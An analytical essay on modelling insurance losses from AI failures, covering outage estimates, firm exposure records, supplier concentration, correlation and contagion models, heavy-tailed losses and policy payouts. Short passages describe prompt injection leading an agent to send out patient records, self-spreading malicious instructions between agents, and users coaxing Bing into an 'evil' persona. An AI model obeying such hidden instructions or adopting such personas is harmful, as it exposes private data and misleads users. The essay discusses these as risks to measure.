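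Other firms estimated only the insured loss. Guy Carpenter looked for similar events in cyber modeling firms' catalogs, then adjusted their reach and duration to match this one. It kept only the coverage for lost business, because an accident involves no ransom demands and much less investigation than an attack. *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024) reports that Coalition, a cyber insurer, estimated losses for US policyholders. Hampden gives the lower end of its range as $270 million.

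CyberCube used its own model to estimate that the Amazon outage affected nearly 70,000 organizations. It expected the insured loss to be near the bottom of its range, because Amazon would probably compensate customers and many wouldn't bother to claim.

| Event | Estimate by | What it counts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies | $5.4 billion |
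| CrowdStrike | Parametrix | Insured part of those losses | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CrowdStrike | Guy Carpenter | Insured losses worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike | CyberCube | Insured losses worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| CrowdStrike | Coalition | Insured losses, US policyholders | $270 million to $960 million |
| Amazon | Parametrix | Losses of US companies | $500 million to $650 million |
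| Amazon | CyberCube | Insured losses | $38 million to $581 million |

The top of CyberCube's range for Amazon is 15 times the bottom. All of these figures are early estimates rather than counts of paid claims, so a modeler who fits a damage function to them is partly copying the assumptions in other companies' models. Parametrix also sells insurance against cloud failures, so it benefits when uninsured losses look large. Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that people in the industry described the outage's financial impact on insurers as negligible a year later.

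Modelers should fit a damage function to the whole loss, not just the insured part. According to Guy Carpenter, cyber policies typically start to cover lost business only after 4 to 12 hours. Many firms recovered from the CrowdStrike outage before then, so they suffered damage but had no insured loss.

The average loss of $44 million allows a rough check of the invented curves. The 499 companies had total yearly revenue of $17.94 trillion, or about $690 million a week each, so the loss was 6.4% of an average company's weekly revenue. The first formula gives that loss after 11 hours of lost work without a fallback, or after about three days with one. Both durations are believable for this outage, so the modeler can't tell which is right without knowing how many hours each firm was disrupted and whether its fallback worked.

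The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages also differ from each other. Companies that relied on physical computers recovered more slowly from the CrowdStrike failure than those using the cloud. Healthcare companies also suffered heavily, although Parametrix finds them less exposed to cloud failures. Parametrix warns insurers against relying on CrowdStrike alone to model cloud outages. An AI service that stops responding would probably resemble the Amazon outage more closely, while a faulty AI component installed on a firm's own machines could be more like CrowdStrike. Neither outage helps estimate the damage from wrong answers that nobody notices.

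Losses also depend on whether the event is an accident or an attack. Guy Carpenter estimates that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cause $600 million to $2 billion in insurable losses, twice its estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. Some of the difference comes from costs that are largely absent in an accident, such as restoring data and paying extortionists. Lost days alone are therefore not a sufficient measure for both, so the modeler should fit a separate damage function to each.

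Both outages were also short for most firms, so they provide little evidence about long ones. If a modeler fits the more flexible formula to a 6.4% loss after 11 hours, the predicted loss after five days is 19% with k = 0.5, 50% with k = 1 and nearly 100% with k = 2. Until a major AI service fails for several days, modelers will have to choose between those curves based on what firms can tell them about their stocks, their staff and how long their customers would wait.

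## Recording who depends on AI and for what

A modeler can't apply an outage curve to a firm without knowing how much of its work stops when an AI service goes down, and whether anyone has tested a fallback. This information is held inside the firm or its suppliers, and some of it changes within weeks, whereas the building details in a hurricane model change slowly and are easy to check.

The database should have one record for each use of AI, because a single firm can have very different exposures. If a hospital uses the same model to draft letters and recommend doses, a faulty update might cause embarrassing errors in the letters and fatal errors in the doses.

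### One firm's record

Calloway Billing is an invented company that bills health insurers on behalf of 300 medical clinics and earns $1 million a week. It uses AI mainly to choose the billing codes for each patient's visit.

| Field | Entry | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and sector | Calloway Billing, medical billing | Insurance application | Sector labels can be too broad |
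| Income | $1 million a week | Accounts | Reliable, but no guide to AI use |
| Work that depends on AI | 70% of income, 5,000 coding decisions a day | Managers and system logs | Few firms have measured it |
| Model and version | Provider A's August 2026 version, inside a vendor's product | Vendor | Vendor may switch without notice |
| Cloud host | Cloud company B, Virginia region | Vendor or provider | Customers often don't know |
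| Connectors and permissions | Reads patient records, sends bills under $2,000 by itself | System settings | Staff can add connections at any time |
| Human approval | Staff check larger bills, 4% of the total | Logs of corrections | Practice may differ from the rule |
| Fallback | Coding by hand, which handled 80% of bills in a March test | Test report | A one-day test may not predict a long outage |
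| Indirect dependence | Call center also uses provider A; payment processor unknown | Suppliers | Suppliers have suppliers of their own |
| People affected | 4,000 patients a day | Firm's records | Other firms may record the same people |
| Date observed | September 14, 2026 | Whoever makes the entry | Fields may need separate dates |

"Unknown" must be a permitted entry. If the modeler leaves the payment processor's field blank, someone will eventually read the blank as "none".

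Suppose provider A is down for two days. Calloway loses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 days of work. On the invented curves from the outage example, that costs about $29,000 with a tested fallback and $177,000 without one, so an error in the fallback field alone could change the estimated loss by a factor of six. Modelling a faulty update would require other fields. If the update raised the error rate by 0.5 percentage points for ten days, Calloway's system would choose 0.005 × 5,000 × 10 = 250 extra wrong codes, and staff would check only a few of them.

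Permissions are hard to compare between firms because each has its own list of connected systems. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two" that could simplify this field, under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: handling input from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes inside the firm. If Calloway's system reads documents from outside, it has all three, and instructions hidden in a document could get it to send out patient records. Recording only whether an agent has each ability leaves out a lot, but an insurer can collect three yes-or-no answers from thousands of firms.

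### Four ways to fill in the record

Cyber insurers already use outside scans, which examine a company's internet-facing systems in minutes without its help. Scans cost little to repeat every week, so they are a good way to notice changes. But Laux and colleagues point out that while a scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, it can't easily show what for. They say an insurer would still need to learn, among other things, how widely the company uses the model, what it may connect to, whether an outside firm set it up, and whether actual use follows the company's own rules. They also ask whether AI assists the staff or replaces them. The answer affects the fallback field, because a firm that has dismissed its billing coders can't go back to coding by hand.

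Questionnaires can cover all of this, but the answers may be wrong. Policyholders often misunderstand the questions or misrepresent the facts, according to Trout and colleagues. Laux and colleagues expect even well-meant answers to be wrong or incomplete because companies are changing so fast. Answers can also be wrong because managers don't see all the AI their staff use. Tully, Redfern and colleagues estimate in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that 27% of companies' spending on AI applications comes through products that individual employees take up first. Adding the tools that employees pay for with personal cards could bring the share close to 40%. Insurers can get better answers by asking for facts they can check, such as the date of the last fallback test and the share of work it handled.

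A foundation model provider could report how much each customer uses its models. Trout and colleagues compare such reporting to the devices that record how commercial drivers drive, and think it would measure exposure better than revenue does. The data would be current and hard for a policyholder to misreport. But provider A's records would show the vendor of the coding product as the customer, and Calloway might not appear in them at all. This arrangement is common, as Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI uses ready-made in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. The insurer would therefore need data from vendors too, along with each policyholder's consent. The volume of use is also a poor guide to consequences, since summarizing a long meeting takes far more text than paying an invoice.

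Regulators' registers are the only source here that the law requires firms to complete. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including the business functions each contract supports. EU supervisors used the registers to choose 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In Britain, the Treasury can similarly designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. These rules cover only finance, so the registers would omit Calloway and its clinics. Supervisors also keep the firm-level entries confidential, and a contract with a software vendor may not show which AI model the product uses.

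An insurer could use scans to detect changes and a short set of questions to find out what those changes mean. Regular access to system settings and logs could be worth the cost for its largest policyholders.

### From chip machines to office software

The record for Calloway names a vendor, a model provider and a cloud company. Most of the eight supply-chain layers that Laux and colleagues list are further from the customer than these three.

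| Layer | Example | Likely effect if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines that print circuits on chips | New chips run short after some months |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | New chips run short sooner |
| Computing hardware and its software | Nvidia's processors and CUDA software | Data centers can't expand |
| Clouds and data centers | Microsoft Azure | Services fail within minutes |
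| Models | Foundation models | Every product using the model fails |
| Access platforms | Azure AI Foundry | Customers can't reach a model that still works |
| Tools for building applications | LangChain | Developers can't maintain their products |
| Business applications | Microsoft Copilot | Staff lose the tool |

The effects in the last column are rough judgments. A flaw can also do harm where a stoppage would not. If the company that makes LangChain closed, existing applications would keep running, but a security hole in the software could affect all of them. Laux and colleagues think accumulation is most likely to come from the layers nearest the customer. Energy supply, geopolitics, capital markets, regulation and networks constrain the whole chain.

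The layers overlap. Microsoft appears in three of them, and Lightwave's *Enterprise cloud market spending surpassed $143B in Q2* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers. A modeler should therefore keep a separate table of suppliers, with one row per service and links to the services it relies on. If provider A moves to a different data center, the modeler changes one row instead of thousands of firms' records.

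The supplier table also makes it possible to add up indirect dependence. The exposure to supplier s is

E(s) = Σⱼ Vⱼ × uⱼₛ

where Vⱼ is firm j's income and uⱼₛ is the share of its work that stops if s fails, whether the firm deals with s directly or not. Suppose Calloway's call center supports a further 5% of its income. Its share for provider A is then 75%, and it contributes $750,000 a week to the total. The coding work also needs cloud company B, but a failure of both suppliers would stop that 70% only once. The modeler therefore can't add the exposures to A and B together.

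Some links can pass on defects but not outages. Tully and colleagues report that Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its internal model on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An outage at Alibaba wouldn't stop Cursor, because Cursor can run its own copy, but a defect in Qwen could have passed into Cursor's model. Each link in the table therefore needs a label for the kind of failure it can pass on.

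### What the concentration figures count

Trout and colleagues credit three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as a share of "the market" and as a share of the enterprise market for model APIs, the connections through which other software uses a model. Only the last description matches their source, a report by Tully and colleagues for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

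That report estimated that Anthropic received 40% of US companies' API spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in all. In November 2025 the researchers surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies, and asked what share of their AI work ran on each model. They weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and compared the results with published accounts. Shares of spending are a poor guide to how many firms depend on each provider. If one firm spends $8 million with one provider and two others spend $1 million each with a second provider, the first provider has 80% of the spending but a third of the firms.

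API spending also accounted for only $12.5 billion of the $37 billion that companies spent on generative AI in 2025, by the report's estimate. More went to finished applications, whose makers buy models on their customers' behalf. The 88% is not a share of AI agents either, which are the subject of Trout and colleagues' paper, and only 16% of large companies' deployments were true agents.

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so the ranking deserves some caution. Langfuse (2025), a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, found a very different order in its data for September 2025, with OpenAI at 55.3%, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3%. Its customers may be different kinds of firms from those Menlo surveyed. The shares also change quickly. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, a total of 77%, so "over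 80%" would have been wrong a few months before the survey that supports it.

Trout and colleagues also say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on. They cite a Statista chart of the whole cloud market, which appears to use estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Those estimates are shares of worldwide spending on all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and company databases. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the three companies a combined share of 63% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 61% two years earlier.

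The share has hardly moved since. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives Amazon 28%, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, which again add up to 63%. The article's combined figure of 67% is the top three's share of public cloud services only, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years*. It excludes the private clouds that suppliers host for single customers.

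| Source | Date | Top three | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | 77% | Companies' use of language models |
| Langfuse | September 2025 | 76% | Usage in Langfuse's own data |
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | 88% | US companies' spending on model APIs |
| Synergy Research Group | Third quarter of 2025 | 63% | World spending on cloud infrastructure |
| CRN | Second quarter of 2026 | 63% | World spending on cloud infrastructure |
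| Synergy Research Group | Second quarter of 2026 | 67% | World spending on public cloud only |

These figures support the claim that a few suppliers matter a great deal, but the model cannot use any of them as the probability that a particular firm depends on a particular provider.

### What nobody tracks

Trout and colleagues name several measures of concentration that, they believe, nobody tracks systematically:

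- the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the same three model providers
- the percentage that rely on the same two or three cloud companies or other key services
- the percentage that use the same data sources and the same connections to outside tools
- the network of dealings between agents, including its single points of failure
- the amount of traffic between agents along each link of that network

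The first item is essentially the number given as over 80% in the paper's summary, which is another reason to treat that figure as a stand-in. Trout and colleagues also want to know the size and age of the models that agents use, and how many agents have passed a recognized safety standard. They suggest that researchers might later record tendencies such as flattery or willingness to cooperate.

The network of agents is the hardest to record. A firm can list its regular suppliers, but its purchasing agent may deal with a different seller's agent every hour, and may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. Trout and colleagues note that Google's protocol for communication between agents doesn't solve the problem of verifying identity when agents from different organizations interact on the open web. A modeler could start with records from the marketplaces and payment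 companies that many agents use. These would show which firms deal with each other most through those companies, but would miss direct dealings.

### Several models and a backup provider

Trout and colleagues argue that one provider's failure might do less damage than its market share suggests, because each provider has several families of models, which fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. They cite no evidence that most developers keep such a backup.

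Separate model families limit the damage when a defect or a government order affects one model, but not when customers can't log in or the data center that runs all the models loses power. The exposure record therefore needs to list the exact model as well as the provider.

A backup provider is more valuable, provided it has spare capacity. Suppose Anthropic fails and its customers try to move half their work to OpenAI and Google. If we use shares of API spending as a rough measure of workload, those two companies normally handle 48% of the market's work and would receive another 20 percentage points, an increase of 42%. If customers moved all their work, the increase would be 83%. We don't know whether the two companies could absorb either increase at short notice. The backup may also run in the same cloud region as the main service, so one outage could stop both. If the main model is giving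 wrong answers, the firm won't switch until somebody notices.

The record should therefore include the backup's cloud host and the date the backup last handled real work. If there is no such date, the modeler should treat the backup as untested.

### Formats to build on

Open Exposure Data, a free standard maintained by the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, specifies how to record properties, policies and reinsurance contracts so that different companies' catastrophe models can read the same files. It grew out of property insurance, where most of the data is tied to a building's location. For cyber risk, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and RMS published a schema in 2016 that is organized around the insured company and the kinds of cyber loss its policy covers. An AI format could keep the company and policy fields from these standards and add two tables, one for uses of AI and one for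 suppliers.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed indicators in October 2025 for monitoring AI in finance, including banks' dependence on outside suppliers. One of its concerns is how easily a firm could replace a supplier. Calloway's record has no field for this and should add one, because a firm that needs six months to change suppliers is much worse off after a permanent withdrawal than one that needs a week.

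A shared format would let insurers combine their records and see how many policyholders across the market use the same service. They would still have to agree on what counts as "depending" on AI. If one insurer counts every firm whose staff use a chatbot and another counts only firms that would lose income without it, their combined total would be meaningless.

### How fast a record ages

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that had rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 and 9.7% in August 2025. An insurer with a perfect list of AI users in September 2023 that never updated it would have been missing at least 31% of users by February 2024 and at least 62% by August 2025. The bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, so newer figures are higher and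 not comparable with these.

Information about suppliers also goes out of date. If 3% of firms change their main model provider each month, 31% of entries are wrong after a year. If an insurer asks at each annual renewal, and renewals are spread evenly over the year, its records are six months old on average, and a record of that age has about a 17% chance of being wrong. Asking every quarter would cut this to about 5%.

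Each field should have its own date because some change faster than others. Calloway's sector may stay the same for decades, but its vendor could change the model next week. With these dates, the simulation can account for the chance that an old entry is wrong. If the provider entry is six months old, for example, the simulation would keep Calloway with provider A in 83% of simulated years and assign it to a competitor in the rest.

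### People outside the insured firms

Calloway's 4,000 patients a day have no contract with Calloway, but its record includes them because its mistakes could affect them. Laux and colleagues give real cases of this kind. A lawsuit involving Workday, which makes personnel software, alleges that employers' use of AI in hiring led to age discrimination. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her. Job applicants and pedestrians don't choose the AI system that affects them, and a database built only from customer lists would leave them out.

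Adding up the "people affected" field across firms can count the same person more than once. If three firms in one city each record 4,000 people a day, the number of different people could be from 4,000 to 12,000, depending on the overlap. For some events, the modeler can estimate that overlap from where people live or which hospitals they use.

Other people have no connection to any insured firm. They include the staff and customers of uninsured businesses, people who rely on government services, and anyone an AI-assisted pathogen might infect. To count their deaths and injuries, the model needs a population table with the number of people in each area, their ages and nearby hospital capacity. Pandemic modelers already use tables like this. Calloway's patients would be in the population table too, so the modeler has to decide for each event which table to count them from.

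## Shared causes and exposure without a ceiling

Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. The expected total is $100 million a year, whether or not the claims are correlated. But the cost of a very bad year depends almost entirely on whether many firms can have claims at once.

| How claims arise | 1-in-50-year total | 1-in-200-year total | 1-in-1,000-year total |
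|---|---|---|---|
| Independently at each firm | $170 million | $190 million | $210 million |
| All from one AI model with a 1% chance of failing | nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| From three such models that fail independently, each serving a third of the firms | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Mostly at each firm, with a 0.1% chance that a shared model fails | $160 million | $180 million | $10 billion |

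The last row is the most dangerous for an insurer. Each firm still has a 1% chance of a claim, but a tenth of that risk comes from a model they all use. The 1-in-200-year total is slightly lower than with independent claims because fewer claims arise separately. EU rules require insurers to hold capital against that total, so an insurer would hold slightly less than for independent claims, even though it could lose $10 billion.

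Insuring more firms doesn't help either when one model causes all the claims. The standard deviation of total claims is then about ten times the expected total for any number of firms. With independent claims, it falls from 31% of the expected total for 1,000 firms to 16% for 4,000, in line with the square-root rule that Gomes gives.

### Common shocks, copulas and contagion

A common-shock model lists the causes that firms share and gives each one a probability. If s is the chance of the shared failure and q is the chance that a firm has a claim for its own reasons, the firm's total chance is

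p = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

The last row of the table uses s = 0.1% and q = 0.9%. An event catalog works this way, with one row for each shared cause. The method assumes that firms are independent apart from the listed causes, so if the modeler forgets a cause, the model treats the resulting claims as unrelated.

A copula describes how losses move together without naming a cause. In a common version, each firm j gets a hidden score

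Xⱼ = √r × M + √(1 − r) × εⱼ

where M is a random number shared by all firms, εⱼ is the firm's own random number, and r is the correlation between any two firms' scores. Both random numbers follow a normal distribution. A firm has a claim if its score falls below −2.33, which happens 1% of the time. With r = 0.2, the thousand firms have a 1-in-200-year total of about $950 million.

Another version, the Student-t copula, adds a second shared random number that occasionally magnifies every score at once. With four degrees of freedom and the same r and 1% chance per firm, the total is about $2.7 billion. The two copulas differ mainly in what they assume about extreme years, and few insurers have enough of those years on record to choose between them.

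A contagion model starts with one failure and passes it along the links between firms. Suppose each firm's AI agent deals with ten others, and a malicious instruction that copies itself has a 5% chance of passing along each link. Each affected firm then affects 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 firms. At 9% per link, it reaches about ten. At 15%, each firm affects 1.5 others, and an outbreak that doesn't die out early reaches about 58% of the network, or $5.8 billion of claims. The result depends on how the firms are linked and on small differences in a probability that nobody has measured outside experiments. Trout and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated self-spreading instructions only as a proof of concept.

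We can't reliably estimate the inputs to any of these models from AI loss data, because each year adds only one observation of the shared cause. If a shared failure has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 99% chance that ten years of records will contain none, and the claims would then look independent.

Insurers haven't published even the short records they have. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. None of the insurers whose products explicitly cover AI had published data on how claims on those products develop over time. Two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had offered such cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018 but doesn't publish losses for it.

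Common shocks are the best starting point for AI because engineers can at least debate how often a particular provider might fail. They would find it much harder to judge the correlation parameter r in a copula. A modeler can still use a copula to test how much the results would change if firms shared causes of loss that the catalog omits.

### When nothing has failed

Interactions among many agents fit none of these models well. Trout and colleagues describe a feedback loop involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users prompted it to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then picked up those posts as context for later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out.

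There was no outside shock to put in a catalog. A copula with a fixed r holds dependence constant, but here each round made the next more likely. A map of business links would not have shown the connection either, because it ran through public web pages.

Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly identified it as fake. The agents took their agreement as confirmation, without checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw. A contagion model would have no failure to transmit between them, because both had identified the scam correctly.

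A modeler could simulate the AI agents, but would have to assume how they respond to one another. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise from interactions between agents. They recommend building test environments with many agents, where researchers could measure how often harmful feedback starts. Until then, the modeler can include these failures as scenarios but has little basis for estimating how often they occur.

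### Leung and colleagues' insurability test

Leung and colleagues judge AI risks by six conditions for insurability, condensed from eight that Berliner proposed in 1982. They find that hallucination, in which a language model invents facts, meets all six, while the failure of a shared foundation model fully meets only two.

| Condition | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
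| Insurers can estimate their probability and size | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The maximum loss has a bound | Met | Not met |
| Buyers and insurers can agree on a premium | Met | Not met |
| Policyholders don't cause losses deliberately or through carelessness | Met | Met |

Losses from the failure of a provider's model are random in the sense that no customer chooses when it fails. Customer carelessness is also a small problem, since customers don't control the provider. Insurers can learn something about the probability of failure from providers' reports on past outages, although serious failures are rare. But the losses are not independent, because a failure affects every customer of the model at once.

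However, the same claim can fit both columns. One of Leung and colleagues' examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model invent facts in response to certain prompts. An insurer who receives the first claim for an invented fact may not know whether it is an isolated error or the first of many with the same cause.

Their finding on premiums is less convincing. They argue that a premium reflecting the largest correlated loss would be more than any customer would plausibly pay, but they give no figures. Suppose the insurer of the thousand firms holds enough capital to cover the 1-in-200-year total beyond expected claims, and its investors want 8% a year on that capital. These are the resulting premiums, leaving out other expenses:

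| | Expected claims per firm | Cost of capital per firm | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | $100,000 | $7,200 | $107,200 |
| One shared model | $100,000 | $792,000 | $892,000 |

The higher premium is about 9% of each firm's $10 million limit. Most firms would refuse to pay that, since it is many times the usual price of cyber cover. But it falls within the 6% to 10% range mentioned earlier for leading AI developers. A large insurer could also charge less, because some of the capital it holds for hurricanes could back this risk too. Cover is much more expensive because the firms' losses are not independent, but it is unclear how many firms would still buy it.

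### What "unbounded" can mean

Leung and colleagues also call the maximum loss "unbounded in the limit", because the number of insured firms that depend on a shared model is large and growing. Taken literally, this is wrong for a single insurer. A thousand policies with limits of $10 million each can't cost more than $10 billion in claims. Doubling the number of policies doubles the bound, but the insurer can stop selling before then. The bound may be looser than it looks if several policies cover the same firm or the insurer pays legal costs on top of the limit.

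The claim is more reasonable for the insurance market as a whole, because so much cover for AI is silent, meaning that the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses, that nobody knows which limits to add up.

Society's loss has a much higher ceiling, which is the loss of everything. No government could set aside enough money to cover a loss like the $82,000 trillion calculated earlier for human extinction, but having a ceiling affects how the average loss is calculated.

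"Unbounded" can also describe the average itself. Suppose an AI catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and larger losses become rarer according to a power law:

P(L > x) = (x ÷ m)^(−α), for x ≥ m

where m is $1 billion and α controls how quickly the probability falls. The average loss per catastrophe is

E[L] = m × α ÷ (α − 1)

if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, even though every individual loss is finite. At α = 1, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are ten times larger than losses between $1 billion and $10 billion and a tenth as likely, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. So does every later tenfold range, and there is no last one.

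Any ceiling makes the average finite. Here the modeler reduces every loss above the ceiling to the ceiling itself:

| α | Average with a $100 billion ceiling | With a $10 trillion ceiling | With a $1,000 trillion ceiling | With no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.8 billion | $2.98 billion | $2.998 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.0 | $5.6 billion | $10.2 billion | $14.8 billion | infinite |
| 0.8 | $8.6 billion | $27.5 billion | $75.2 billion | infinite |

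The ceiling hardly matters when α is 1.5, but when α is 0.8 it matters more than anything else in the calculation. Small claims are as poor a guide to α here as they were in the earlier extrapolation from AI incidents. Hofert and Wüthrich found an infinite mean for nuclear accidents, which shows that the problem can arise with real losses.

Pooling fails when tails are this heavy, even if losses are independent. If α is 0.8 and losses have no ceiling, an insurer that takes on ten times as many of these risks collects ten times the premium, but its typical total loss rises about 18-fold.

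An exceedance curve avoids the infinite average, as it does for extinction. One catastrophe in 200 costs more than about $750 billion if α is 0.8, and more than about $34 billion if α is 1.5. The modeler can report either figure without choosing a ceiling, as long as the figure is below any plausible ceiling.

### Weitzman's argument

Economists have argued about such tails in climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that heavy tails can result from ignorance alone. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of today's, and suppose its logarithm, Y, follows a normal distribution. If economists knew the spread of Y, they could treat extreme falls in consumption as vanishingly rare.

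But they have to estimate the spread from limited evidence. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. With five past observations and a standard starting assumption about the spread, the chance of a fall five times the estimated spread rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 490. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law after any finite number.

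Weitzman then values one more unit of consumption at C^(−η), a common formula in which η measures aversion to risk. As Y falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability of such a low Y shrinks only as a power law. Their product grows without limit, so the average value of one more unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result, known as the dismal theorem, implies that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the future.

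Weitzman gets a finite answer by placing a very large but finite value on the survival of civilization, much as agencies place a value on a statistical life. The answer depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. He concludes that a simulation has to go very deep into the tail before anyone should trust it. The same advice applies to AI losses, because modelers must also estimate their scale from very few observations.

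### The replies, and what a cutoff does

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, made the most detailed reply. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), he agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he objected to the formula for valuing consumption because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept some tiny risks of total ruin, so the value of avoiding ruin must be finite.

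Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in economic history, using ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that the tail was too thin to produce an infinite result unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This is weaker evidence about global catastrophes than it seems, because a country recovering from a war can get aid and trade from others, but after a worldwide disaster there might be nobody left to provide them. His estimates also point to a heavier tail among the worst declines, the most extreme of which all come from Liberia.

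He also objects that the theorem doesn't show which policy to choose. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they add the same loss to every option and don't affect the choice between them. An insurer can therefore ignore human extinction when setting a deductible, but a government has to consider it when deciding whether to restrict a dangerous AI model.

The argument over truncation, or cutting off the tail at some maximum, matters most for a catastrophe model. Nordhaus cites a proof by Costello and colleagues that the infinite result disappears if the uncertain quantity has an upper bound. He used ice-core data to propose a maximum of about 12°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already argued that even if warming has a limit, the damage at very high temperatures is so uncertain that the only real bound is something like the value of civilization.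 Similarly, knowing the maximum number of hospitals that a faulty AI update could reach doesn't put a limit on the harm if the damage function is a guess.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite answer comes from assumptions nobody has to accept, and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. But truncation only replaces the infinite answer with a finite one that may depend on where the modeler put the cutoff.

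Nordhaus illustrates a practical check for this with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first consider earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%, then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. They can ignore rarer earthquakes if the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends on the rarest ones.

An AI modeler can do the same by raising the ceiling on losses tenfold and rerunning the model. An insurer's results should stop changing once the ceiling is above its policy limits, but a government's average loss may keep rising. If it does, the government should publish the ceiling beside the average and base its decisions on results from several ceilings.

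## From loss to payment, and losses no one can pay

A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, so somebody else bears any loss above it. The financial part of a catastrophe model calculates how much of each simulated loss falls on the firm, its insurer, the reinsurer and everyone else.

### What a policy pays

Suppose an AI provider fails for five days and a freight company with no fallback can do no work. Its exposed value is $10 million, so on the earlier outage curve it loses $5 million. Its cyber policy has a limit of $3 million, a deductible of $500,000 and a waiting period of 12 hours, during which the insurer pays nothing for lost income. The curve puts the loss in those 12 hours at $670,000. The insurer pays

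payment = c × min(limit, max(0, loss − loss in the waiting period − deductible))

where c is 1 if the policy covers the cause and 0 if an exclusion removes it. Without the limit, the insurer would owe $3.83 million. With it, the insurer pays $3 million and the company bears the other $2 million. After a one-day outage, the company would lose $1.3 million and the insurer would pay only about $130,000.

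Many liability policies have an aggregation clause, which joins related claims into one. This can help or hurt the policyholder, depending on the size of the individual claims. Suppose that, because of a faulty update, Calloway Billing costs each of its 300 clinics $40,000, or $12 million in all. Its policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $10 million, both per claim. If the claims are separate, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one, the insurer pays $10 million. But if each clinic had lost $200,000, the insurer would owe $45 million for separate claims, unless a yearly limit reduced that amount, and still only $10 million for a single claim.

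Reinsurance comes last. If the freight company's insurer has 400 identical customers, the five-day outage costs the insurer $1.2 billion. A reinsurer that has agreed to cover up to $500 million of the insurer's losses above $200 million from any one event would pay the full $500 million, leaving the insurer with $700 million.

### Silent and overlapping cover

For silent coverage, nobody knows c until a court or a settlement decides it. If lawyers give each of the 400 freight companies a 50% chance of being covered, the expected payment is $600 million. If the modeler draws the outcome separately for each policy, the simulated total will almost always be between $540 million and $660 million. But if the policies share the same wording, one ruling could settle them all, and the insurer would pay either nothing or $1.2 billion. So the modeler should draw the legal outcome once for each wording.

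Several policies may also apply to the same event. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's advice to policyholders, suggests that discrimination by a hiring tool might fall under employment or directors' liability cover, and losses from a failed logistics platform under cyber or property cover. Leung and colleagues explain that such cases are hard to settle because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or just part of the background, and each description points to a different policy.

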